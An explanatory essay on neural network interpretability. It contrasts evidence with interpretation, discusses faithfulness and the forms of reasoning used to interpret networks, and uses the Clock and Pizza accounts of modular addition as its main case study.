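# When Is an Interpretation of a Neural Network a Good Hypothesis? Testability, Defined Variables and Forms of Reasoning

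## What is the difference between evidence from a neural network and an interpretation of it?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. They can read every number inside the network exactly, but someone has to propose what the numbers mean. The proposal might be that a high value shows the network relying on a certain word, or that a certain layer detects edges, and it may be wrong. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) call the numbers *evidence* and the proposal an *interpretation*. They hold that a good interpretation resembles a good experimental hypothesis.

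### From input to output

A neural network computes an output from an input in a series of arithmetic steps called layers. The input, such as a photograph, a sound or a sentence, is represented as a list of numbers. A layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, the *weights*, adds up the products, usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. The last list is the output. In a classifier, it holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the desired ones. After that, the weights stay fixed. The numbers that the layers produce between an input and its output are the *activations*, which differ from input to input.

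Language models, and many image models, also contain attention layers. Such a model first cuts its input into tokens (in text, words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer combines the lists x̄₁ to x̄ₜ for t tokens into a sum Σ αⱼx̄ⱼ, where the multipliers αⱼ are the *attention weights*. Despite their name, attention weights behave like activations, because the network computes them afresh for every input.

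A *gradient* is the rate at which one number in a network rises or falls when another is changed slightly. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use a network that classifies everyday sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's energy at each frequency over time. They took the gradient of the sixth layer's activations with respect to the spectrogram, found the large values at certain moments in the middle and high frequencies, and concluded that the layer locates particular acoustic events there. This conclusion is an interpretation, and it goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which is the gradient values. Those values show only where a small change to the spectrogram would alter the layer's activations most.

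### The usual instruments

Five more terms come up constantly in this work.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations. In work that Cirillo and colleagues survey, Glazer and co-authors used probes on a speech recogniser to tell categories of words apart, with 85.6% accuracy at the last layer of its encoder.

An *ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. Neo and co-authors took the image tokens that seemed to carry information about an object, replaced them with an average, and checked whether the model could still identify the object.

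*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one the network produced on another input. Cirillo and colleagues ran their sound classifier on a recording of rain, but replaced the activation of one module in the first block with its activation on a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner score rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed from rain to vacuum cleaner.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task. A standard example, cited in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), is the circuit in the small language model GPT-2 Small for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits were first described in terms of connections between features (properties of the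 input that a network represents), then connections between whole components, and recently features again, now those of sparse autoencoders.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of many rarely active features. It takes an activation vector a, computes a longer vector h = ReLU(Wa + b), where ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and then reconstructs an approximation â from h. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total size of the entries in h, which drives most of them to zero. Kim et al. used a sparse autoencoder to remove language identity from a multilingual search system so that it would match texts by meaning, regardless of language.

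All of these instruments yield evidence, including the ones that intervene in the network. In the vacuum cleaner example, patching any of the first three modules of its kind flipped the prediction, and Cirillo and colleagues conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for it. But the early modules might only pass on what the spectrogram contains, while later layers determine which sound it is. Overwriting an early module would flip the prediction in that case too, so the score of 7.753 fits both interpretations.

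In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise treat a feature's label, such as "active on legal language", as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. They rate a label as weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected examples that activate the feature. They also warn that a feature may predict sentiment, or allow an engineer to steer it, even if the model does not use that feature to determine sentiment.

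### The framework

Rizzo and colleagues describe a model M as a chain of N transformation steps, s₁ to s_N, which in a neural network can be layers. Training could produce many different functions at each step, and it settles on one of them, f̂ᵢ. The whole model is the composition of f̂₁ through f̂_N. The model's output does not show which functions these are. For example, a network that tells photographs of zebras from photographs of salmon may use stripes and gills, or savannas and rivers, and both methods give the same answers on ordinary photographs.

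Evidence is whatever one takes out of the model in the hope of narrowing this down. The framework writes it as

e = ξ(x, ŷ, M)

where x is the input, ŷ the prediction and ξ the *evidence extractor*, a computational method that fetches information about any or all of the three. If ξ is backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, then e is a set of gradients. The word needs some care. In ordinary speech evidence is support for a claim, and some writers on explainability, Merry and co-authors among them, use it for whatever verifies an explanation. In Rizzo and colleagues' sense evidence does not yet support anything. They call it objective and say that it has no inherent meaning.

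The meaning comes from the interpretation, a function g. At bottom it is a guess about one or more of the learned functions f̂ᵢ. Applying it to the evidence produces the *explanation*,

E = g(e, x, ŷ, M)

which answers a "why" question from a user. Suppose a model rates a film review as negative, and e is the list of attention weights over the words of the review. A popular choice of g is that a word's attention weight measures its importance to the output, a reading that researchers have since disputed. With that g, and a high weight on "dull", the explanation runs: the model rated the review negative because of the word "dull". Now take a more cautious g, on which the weights show where one layer gathered information and leave open what the later layers did with it. The list of weights is unchanged, and the explanation is gone.

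Evidence and interpretations can each be local or global. Attention weights and gradients are local evidence because they belong to one input and one prediction. The full set of trained weights is global evidence. A global interpretation leaves out the particular input and prediction and becomes E = g(e, M). Rizzo and colleagues imagine someone collecting a dog and cat classifier's attention maps for a whole dataset, finding that the highlighted regions form clusters of ears and of tails, and drawing a conclusion about how the model treats these animals in general.

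Two quantities then grade the result. *Explanatory potential*, ε, is how much of the model a kind of evidence can explain at all. One can count the steps that the evidence touches (breadth) or estimate how much of each step it touches (depth). *Faithfulness*, φᵢ, is how accurately the interpretation describes what the model does at step i. As one possible way of scoring a whole explanation, Rizzo and colleagues suggest

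Φ = Σ εᵢφᵢ

with the sum running over the steps that involve the evidence. To invent some figures: if the evidence bears on two steps with ε of 0.2 and 0.5, and the interpretation is right about the former (φ = 0.9) and mostly wrong about the latter (φ = 0.1), then Φ = 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23. The large ε makes the mistake expensive.

### A case with nothing hidden

The simplest example Rizzo and colleagues give is linear regression, where the prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input features, ŷ = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ. The evidence is the set of coefficients βᵢ. It has the highest possible explanatory potential because the coefficients describe the model completely. The usual interpretation is that a feature with a higher coefficient contributes more to the prediction.

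Even here the interpretation can go wrong. Imagine a model of monthly rents in euros:

rent = 200 + 10 × (area in square metres) − 30 × (distance from the centre in kilometres)

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its feature. Distance has a coefficient three times the size of area's when measured in kilometres, but only −0.03 when measured in metres, although every prediction stays the same. Rizzo and colleagues therefore require the features to be normalised, or put on a common scale. If flats in the data typically differ from the average by 20 square metres and by 2 kilometres, the normalised coefficients are 200 for area and −60 for distance, so area matters much more. (The comparison must ignore the signs, which they don't state.) An explanation of the prediction for a single flat has to use x as well as e. For example, if a large flat is at exactly the average distance,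 distance explains none of the difference between its rent and the average, whatever the coefficient.

Rizzo and colleagues have no doubt that this interpretation is faithful, given normalisation. That seems right if the claim is about the model rather than the housing market. They use the case to argue against calling some models "intrinsically interpretable", because the coefficients of a regression still need an interpretation, and a reader without training may not understand them.

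### The two criteria

Rizzo and colleagues write in a single sentence that a good interpretation, like a good experimental hypothesis, "(i) is testable, and (ii) clearly defines dependent and independent variables". An independent variable is what the experimenter changes or selects, and a dependent variable is what the experimenter measures in response. In the vacuum cleaner experiment, these would be the choice of module to overwrite and the resulting score. Rizzo and colleagues add that people can form interpretations by deductive, inductive, abductive or other reasoning, and then discuss the human habit of choosing an interpretation by crediting a system with beliefs and intentions.

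The paper does not develop the criteria further. It does not say what would count as a test of an interpretation or how exactly the variables must be defined, and none of its case studies names an independent or a dependent variable. It comes closest in a short passage on faithfulness, which says that a designer can either build a model so that a chosen interpretation must be true of it, or formulate interpretations by trial and error and check them by formal proof or by tests on substitute tasks. According to the paper, formal proofs were still missing from the literature. The longer version, *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence*, by Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, appeared in a medical research journal in December 2025. It keeps the sentence on the criteria almost word for word and adds a short section on abduction.

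### Accurate and convincing

The framework takes its two standards of quality, faithfulness and plausibility, from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* defines faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the interpretation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg objected that many researchers conflated the two or never specified which one they were evaluating.

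An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. A text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will produce fluent reasons of the kind people give, but nothing ensures that those reasons reflect the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

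Checking whether explanations improve people's work also doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on.

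*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines classifiers with two parts: a selector that picks some words from a text and a predictor that receives only those words. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector might decide the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words, for example by picking words near the beginning for one class and near the end for the other. The selected words would still be the predictor's only input, but they would look like nonsense to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it could happen, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one of the systems, it reached 69% accuracy on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and 41% on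 news topics, where guessing gives 25%. They note that this does not prove the predictor used the positions, only that nothing guarantees it did not.

Researchers can measure plausibility fairly easily by asking people. Faithfulness is harder to measure, and Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the interpretation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's analysis rest on three assumptions. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. These are strong assumptions. The zebra and salmon examples challenge the first,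 since a model that relies on stripes and one that relies on grassland would agree on every picture in any ordinary set of photographs but reason differently. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary by task and model.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of judging an interpretation simply faithful or unfaithful. An interpretation is an approximation, so it will deviate from what the model does on some inputs, and a critic can always find a counterexample. The framework's φᵢ is one such measure of degree. The two groups define plausibility differently. Rizzo and colleagues define it as agreement with the user's understanding of the model, and credit Jacovi and Goldberg with a phrase to that effect, but the phrase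 does not appear in the main text of the 2020 paper. An explanation that convinces a user to give up a mistaken understanding of the model is plausible by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but, at first, implausible by Rizzo and colleagues' definition.

### What the framework leaves vague

Explanatory potential is the weakest part. Its definition concerns influence on the model's chain of steps, but in the case studies Rizzo and colleagues measure it in whatever way suits each method. These methods include Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the regions of an image that count towards a class, and SHAP, which assigns each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction.

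| Method | Evidence | Interpretation | Measure of explanatory potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention weights | A token's weight is its importance to the output | Parameters in the attention layer as a share of all parameters |
| Grad-CAM | Importance weights from gradients at a late layer | They mark the parts of the image that most influence the prediction | Parameters analysed as a share of all parameters |
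| SHAP | Predictions on inputs close to x | A simple additive model reproduces the network's behaviour near x | Predictions used as a share of all possible samples near x |
| Linear regression | Coefficients | A higher coefficient means a larger contribution | The maximum |

A component's share of a model's parameters (the trained numbers) measures how large the component is, which is a poor guide to its influence. The modules that Cirillo and colleagues patched in their sound classifier all have the same number of parameters, so each would receive the same ε, yet they single out only the first three as responsible for the vacuum cleaner prediction. For SHAP, Rizzo and colleagues allow that the set of possible samples near x may be infinite. If it is, any finite number of predictions is a zero share of that set, so the evidence has zero potential. By their own rule, such evidence cannot yield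 a faithful explanation, however good the interpretation.

The formula for Φ has these problems too, and because it sums over steps, it also mixes accuracy with coverage. An account of ten steps, each with an ε of 0.1 and a poor φ of 0.3, scores 0.3 in total, while a perfect account of one of those steps scores only 0.1. Someone checking whether a claim about one layer is true should use φ for that layer rather than Φ. But there is no general way to calculate φ either. Rizzo and colleagues expect different types of explanation to need different measures, much as different tasks have different measures of performance.

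Evidence and interpretation are also harder to separate than the notation suggests. A sparse autoencoder derives its features from a model's activations, but which features it finds depends on how many the researcher allowed and on the size of the penalty λ. Rizzo and colleagues partly acknowledge this in the journal version. They distinguish raw evidence, which comes from the model, from processed evidence, which a tool such as SHAP produces from it, and they grant that the tool adds another layer of abstraction and possible bias. A person who interprets a sparse feature is therefore interpreting the effects of the autoencoder's settings as well as the network, and a test that varies only the network cannot distinguish the two.

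## How do deduction, induction and abduction lead to an interpretation?

Rizzo and colleagues name three forms of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction. The three differ in how much support they give a conclusion before anyone has tested it.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished the three forms of reasoning, and *Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with the ears of cats and dogs. *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. Cats have pointy ears and Cheshire is a cat, so Cheshire has pointy ears. The form is "if A then B; A; therefore B", and if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. *Induction* goes from cases to a rule. All the cats someone has met had pointy ears, so cats have pointy ears. More cases and more varied cases make the rule more credible, but the next cat may still be an exception, such as a Scottish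 Fold, whose ears are folded. *Abduction* goes from an observation to something that would account for it. Cheshire has pointy ears and a cat would have pointy ears, so perhaps Cheshire is a cat. The form is "B; if A then B; so perhaps A". This would be a fallacy as a deduction, since foxes have pointy ears too, so it establishes only that A is worth investigating.

### Proposing a hypothesis and accepting it

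People use the word "abduction" both for thinking up a hypothesis and for concluding that it is true. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, separate the two. Peirce's abduction produces a candidate hypothesis. *Inference to the best explanation* compares several candidates and accepts the one that would best explain the facts. Gilbert Harman popularised this second term in 1965, and Peter Lipton later developed the idea. Suppose a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window. A burglar may have taken it, or a friend may have borrowed it and left through the window. A broken lock would make burglary the better explanation, but an apologetic message from the friend would overturn that conclusion.

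Lim and colleagues treat the two activities as one. They use Harman's phrase as a definition of abduction, and their procedure runs from observing an event to choosing the explanation that fits best. Keeping the activities separate is safer, because a comparison covers only the candidates that someone has thought of. Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. The probability of a hypothesis h, given evidence e (in the ordinary sense of the word), is proportional to P(e | h) × P(h), where P(e | h) is how probable e is if h is true and P(h) is how probable h was beforehand. If two mechanisms seem equally likely at the start, and one would produce the observed pattern with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, the first ends up with a probability of 75%. If a third mechanism, just as likely beforehand, would also produce the pattern with probability 0.9, the first mechanism's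 probability is only 43%, but a researcher who hasn't thought of the third will still put it at 75%.

Philosophers disagree about whether Bayes' rule fully captures inference to the best explanation. According to Floridi and colleagues, Lipton and others regard such inferences as Bayesian reasoning without numbers, while Igor Douven holds that a good explanation deserves more credence than the rule gives it.

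### What weights prove and what examples suggest

Deduction about a neural network starts from unusually good premises, because researchers know the weights exactly. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 on inputs x and y computes x − y, then typically replaces negative results with zero. If a second neuron does the same with the opposite weights, their outputs always add up to the absolute difference |x − y|. No experiment could overturn this, but the deduction doesn't show what x and y represent or whether any later layer uses the difference.

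Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a limiting case, the "straightforward explanation", which is the complete record of a network's calculations on one input. This record formally proves that the network gives that output for that input. But it fails as an account of how the network works, because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately. To give a shorter and more general explanation, a researcher usually has to go beyond what can be proved.

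Researchers often arrive at an interpretation by induction. They run many texts through a model, find those that activate a certain neuron most strongly, identify what these texts have in common, and conclude that the neuron detects it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) shows how this can fail in BERT, a language model from 2018. One set of sentences suggested that neuron 221 in the final layer had to do with the meanings of song titles. But among 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, those that activated the neuron most strongly had nothing to do with song titles. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

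Bolukbasi and co-authors attribute this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of possible English. Sentences from the same dataset lie so close together in activation space that a simple classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. The top sentences within one dataset may therefore resemble each other just because they lie close together.

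The induction has two steps, and both are weak. The first generalizes from the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly, which the researcher selected for being extreme, to all the sentences in the dataset. The second generalizes from the dataset to the language. Bolukbasi and co-authors recommend using several datasets, which helps with the second step. The first step would also require looking at sentences that activate the neuron weakly, and at sentences about song titles that don't activate it at all. Some neurons may still have a stable meaning, but these weaknesses support the low rating that Lamsiyah and colleagues give to labels based only on selected examples.

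### A network that adds on a circle

All three forms of reasoning appear in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), one of the most thorough interpretations of a network so far. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to add two numbers, divide the sum by 113 and give the remainder. This is called modular addition. A clock face does it with 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The transformer had one attention layer followed by 512 neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

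The interpretation began with an odd pattern that Tom Lieberum, one of the co-authors, found in the network. Numbers inside it rose and fell periodically as the inputs increased. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, made this pattern precise. The network's embedding, the table that turns each input number into a list of 128 values, contained noticeable waves at only six of 56 possible frequencies. The later parts of the network made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the input's 113 values.

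Nanda proposed an algorithm that would account for the waves. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a frequency of k cycles, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them by the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At 14 cycles, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at 35 cycles it scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from all five frequencies, and the right answer gets the highest total because only it scores high at every frequency.

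This step was abduction. Periodic numbers would be expected if the network added by rotation, so perhaps it does. Nanda and colleagues called the periodicity only suggestive, and then deduced what else would have to be true of the network if it did add this way. In the table, *loss* is the measure of error that training reduces.

| If the network adds by rotation, then | Nanda and colleagues found |
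|---|---|
| The weights leading from the neurons to the output scores consist of waves at the five frequencies | After subtracting these waves, the remainder was under 0.55% of the size of the weights |
| The neurons together supply cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at each frequency | These functions explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance in each of the ten relevant directions |
| The output scores are sums of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) | Five such terms explained 95% of the variance |
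| Deleting one of the five frequencies does damage, and deleting others does not | Deleting any of the five raised the loss significantly, and deleting any other did no harm |
| The network needs the ten directions and nothing else from its neurons | Keeping only these directions halved the loss; removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73) |

Some of these predictions could easily have failed. The identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires two products with equal and opposite coefficients, which periodicity alone would not lead one to expect. At 14 cycles, the measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6.

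When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything in the output scores except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, and they took such improvements as confirmation of their interpretation. These improvements are weaker support than they seem, because the interpretation is supposed to describe this network, including whatever makes it slightly worse than the ideal algorithm. An exact description would have left the loss unchanged. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which idealised networks were built using wave positions extracted from networks that got only 0.40% of answers right. The idealised networks reached 95.8%. The paper concludes that the correct algorithm is already present before grokking, which then sharpens it, but the idealised networks did something that the originals could not. The damage from deleting the five frequencies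 supports Nanda's interpretation better than the improvement from deleting everything else, because it shows that the actual network depended on them.

The last step was an induction. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random starting points, numbers of layers, amounts of data and prime numbers, and found broadly similar results. These results made it natural to suppose that transformers in general learn modular addition this way.

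### A rival nobody had listed

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks don't always learn Nanda's algorithm for modular addition, which they named the Clock. They trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other had its attention weights held constant, so that attention could only pass on a plain sum of its inputs. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, and attention seemed to do this multiplication.

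Zhong and colleagues deduced a test from the Clock's formula. The Clock multiplies the two embeddings, so the effect of a small change to one depends on the value of the other, and the gradients of an output score with respect to the two embeddings generally differ. A network whose two gradients are always equal therefore cannot be using the Clock. On a scale where 100% means that the gradients point in the same direction, the network with constant attention scored 99.37% and the ordinary transformer 33.36%. Unequal gradients are consistent with the Clock but do not prove that a network uses it.

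Zhong and colleagues then proposed the Pizza algorithm for the network with constant attention. It also places a and b on a circle, but takes the midpoint of the straight line between them:

½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on the sum a + b, apart from a possible flip to the opposite side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network only has to determine which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. Handling the flip requires an absolute value, which a pair of simple neurons can compute without multiplication, as in the example of |x − y|.

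The Pizza algorithm has a weakness that makes it easy to recognise. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. On a clock face, this happens to both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The score for the right answer should therefore shrink by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| as a and b approach opposite positions. It shrank this way in the network with constant attention but not in the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding to a single circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with errors at the predicted distances between a and b. With three circles, which lose the direction at different distances, accuracy was 91.4%.

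They also fitted both formulas to the output scores of the network with constant attention, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, although the gradients had already ruled out the Clock. Someone who had thought only of the Clock might have accepted 75% as a decent fit with some noise. The missing third mechanism in the Bayesian example creates the same danger.

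The induction to other networks was even weaker than the existence of two algorithms would suggest. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and only around 10% of the deeper ones did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these arrangements unexplained.

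### What has happened to the Clock since

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the rival accounts describe versions of one method. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders for divisors with no common factor. For example, a number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, must be 8. They guessed that networks would break up addition in this way when the modulus has suitable factors. Early results seemed to support this guess, but the team then noticed that networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor, along with others that matched none, and that the neurons for both kinds behaved alike.

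The researchers therefore loosened the hypothesis. In the *approximate* Chinese remainder theorem, a neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of neighbouring answers on its own circle, and several frequencies together narrow the choice to one. The revised hypothesis led to a new prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Measurements on moduli across several orders of magnitude fitted a logarithmic curve very closely.

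In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) took the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one for each algorithm, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together rather than one at a time. If the ordinary transformer ran the Clock, the inputs to these neurons should form a circle, because attention would already have computed the angle for a + b. The inputs instead formed a filled disc, as expected from the Pizza, and looked nearly identical in the two networks. The same was true of hundreds of newly trained networks. The group concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

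That is a strong conclusion to draw from networks for a single modulus, 59, and much of Nanda's account still holds. The numbers still lie on circles, and the output scores still peak at a + b. The two accounts differ on when the network forms the angle of the sum. Zhong and colleagues also measured very different gradients in the two kinds of network, so the networks are not alike in every respect.

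The broader idea of adding with waves has proved useful beyond Nanda's transformer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how neurons that each have a single frequency combine into a complete algorithm in a simple two-layer network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers given as pictures.

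Modular multiplication had long looked like an exception. Networks learned it, but a Fourier transform showed waves at all frequencies, with no pattern to explain. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers had been using the wrong transform. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so one can multiply by adding exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. Sorting the numbers by exponent before applying the transform leaves only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to be adding exponents. Abduction has to start from a pattern, and here nobody could see the pattern until someone had guessed roughly what the network might be doing.

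### Where candidates come from

The Clock was an easy hypothesis to think of because people are used to adding hours on a dial, whereas hardly anyone adds by taking midpoints inside a circle. People's habits influence which hypotheses they propose. One especially strong habit is to explain the behaviour of things that seem intelligent by *social attribution*, which means crediting them with beliefs, desires, intentions and personality traits. Rizzo and colleagues draw here on Tim Miller's survey of explanation in the social sciences, which reports that people usually explain behaviour this way. Miller distinguishes how people explain behaviour, which is his subject, from what actually causes it.

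The habit works well enough with people, because assuming that someone wants a drink is a good way to predict that they will walk to the kitchen. Applied to a neural network, it produces hypotheses based on reasons that a person might have. Rizzo and colleagues recall an image classifier that recognised huskies by the snow in the background. A person would probably look at the dog's face and coat, so an observer who sees the classifier label many huskies correctly will assume it has learned what huskies look like, and may not think of snow. The term "attention weight" encourages the same mistake, since a person who pays attention to a word usually finds it important.

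Interpretations of this kind almost always seem plausible, because people judge an explanation by comparing it with the reasons they would expect, and those same expectations produced the hypothesis. Agreement among observers adds little support, since they share this habit. The attribution can still be right, and proposing it as a candidate is harmless. The problem arises when a researcher accepts it without first comparing it with other candidates.

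### Choosing between candidates

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a standard for comparing explanations. They were prompted by a case in which two groups, Chughtai and co-authors and Stander and co-authors, gave explanations of how networks learn the same algorithmic task that seemed valid but contradicted each other. They first require any explanation in this field to be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, give a step-by-step causal account and be falsifiable. To rank the explanations that meet these conditions, they collect *explanatory virtues* from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The table gives the main ones, where E is the explanation, x_T the observations available when someone devised it, x_I later observations and k a measure of complexity.

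| Virtue | Meaning | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the observations already made | P(x_T given E) |
| Precision | Makes narrow, risky predictions | Expected value of log P(x_T given E) |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts observations not yet made | P(x_I given E) |
| Simplicity | Involves few entities, has a short description or needs only a short program to generate it | Number of entities, length in bits or k(E) |
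| Unification | Connects many different observations | Expected value of log of P(x_T given E) divided by the product of the separate P(x_T,i given E) |
| Being hard to vary | Loses by any small modification | E is a local maximum of log P(x_T given E) − k(E) |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles about networks | None |

They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Their central claim is that the virtues are "reliable indicators of truth". This is easy to accept for accuracy and fruitfulness. Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to study how their network had developed, which the interpretation was not designed for. They computed what the loss would have been during training if the network had used only those frequencies. This loss started to fall thousands of passes before accuracy on new pairs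 improved, so the algorithm had been forming while that accuracy was still poor. A false interpretation would have been unlikely to reveal such an orderly pattern.

Simplicity is a more doubtful sign that an interpretation is true. The complete record of a network's calculations is the least simple explanation possible, and it is certainly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it as their example of an accurate explanation that is not a good one. That is a fair reason to want simplicity, because simpler interpretations are more useful, but being easier to grasp doesn't make an interpretation more likely to be true.

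A better argument starts from Bayes' rule, where simplicity could affect both how strongly a good fit supports a hypothesis and how probable the hypothesis was before any observations. Nanda's formula explains 95% of the variance in 1.4 million output scores with five adjustable coefficients. A formula with a million coefficients could have fitted almost anything, so its success would have been weak evidence. Simplicity therefore supports belief in Nanda's formula, though only because the formula also fits. Giving simple hypotheses a higher prior probability requires some reason to think that training produces simple mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues did train with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and their networks did not grok without it or something similar. But small weights are not the same as a short description in human terms. The Clock's formula is shorter than the Pizza's,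 yet it was incorrect for the network with constant attention.

The simplicity of an interpretation also depends on the language used to describe it. The same network's modular multiplication looked very complicated when described with one set of waves and simple when described with another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity. They report that measuring it by description length instead of the number of active features helps to determine how many features a sparse autoencoder should have.

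The formula for unification gives the same score to all explanations that predict every observation with certainty. It takes the joint probability of the observations under an explanation E, divides it by the product of their individual probabilities under E, and takes the logarithm. If E predicts every observation with certainty, all these probabilities are 1 and the logarithm is zero. A single algorithm that accounts for every sum would therefore score no better than a list of all the answers, so the formula doesn't capture whatever makes the algorithm valuable.

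Unifying explanations in this area also have a mixed record. Chughtai and co-authors extended Nanda's algorithm to a family of mathematical operations, including ways of reordering a list. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and co-authors then trained networks on reordering under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, which meant that the unified account, though elegant, was wrong.

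McCracken and colleagues' own unification illustrates another risk, that an account can cover more cases by being less specific about each. Their "approximate cosets" are runs of neighbouring numbers on a neuron's circle, with hardly any limit on length. Any neuron that follows a cosine wave is active on such a run, so finding that neurons are active on approximate cosets adds little to finding that they follow cosine waves. The prediction about the logarithm, by contrast, could have failed, because the number of frequencies could have grown in some other way. That result is a reason to believe the account, and it would be just as good a reason if the account covered only one kind of network. Simplicity and unification are sensible guides to which hypothesis to test first, since a simple or general one usually makes more predictions that can fail, but neither adds much once the results are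 in.

### Whose reasoning is it?

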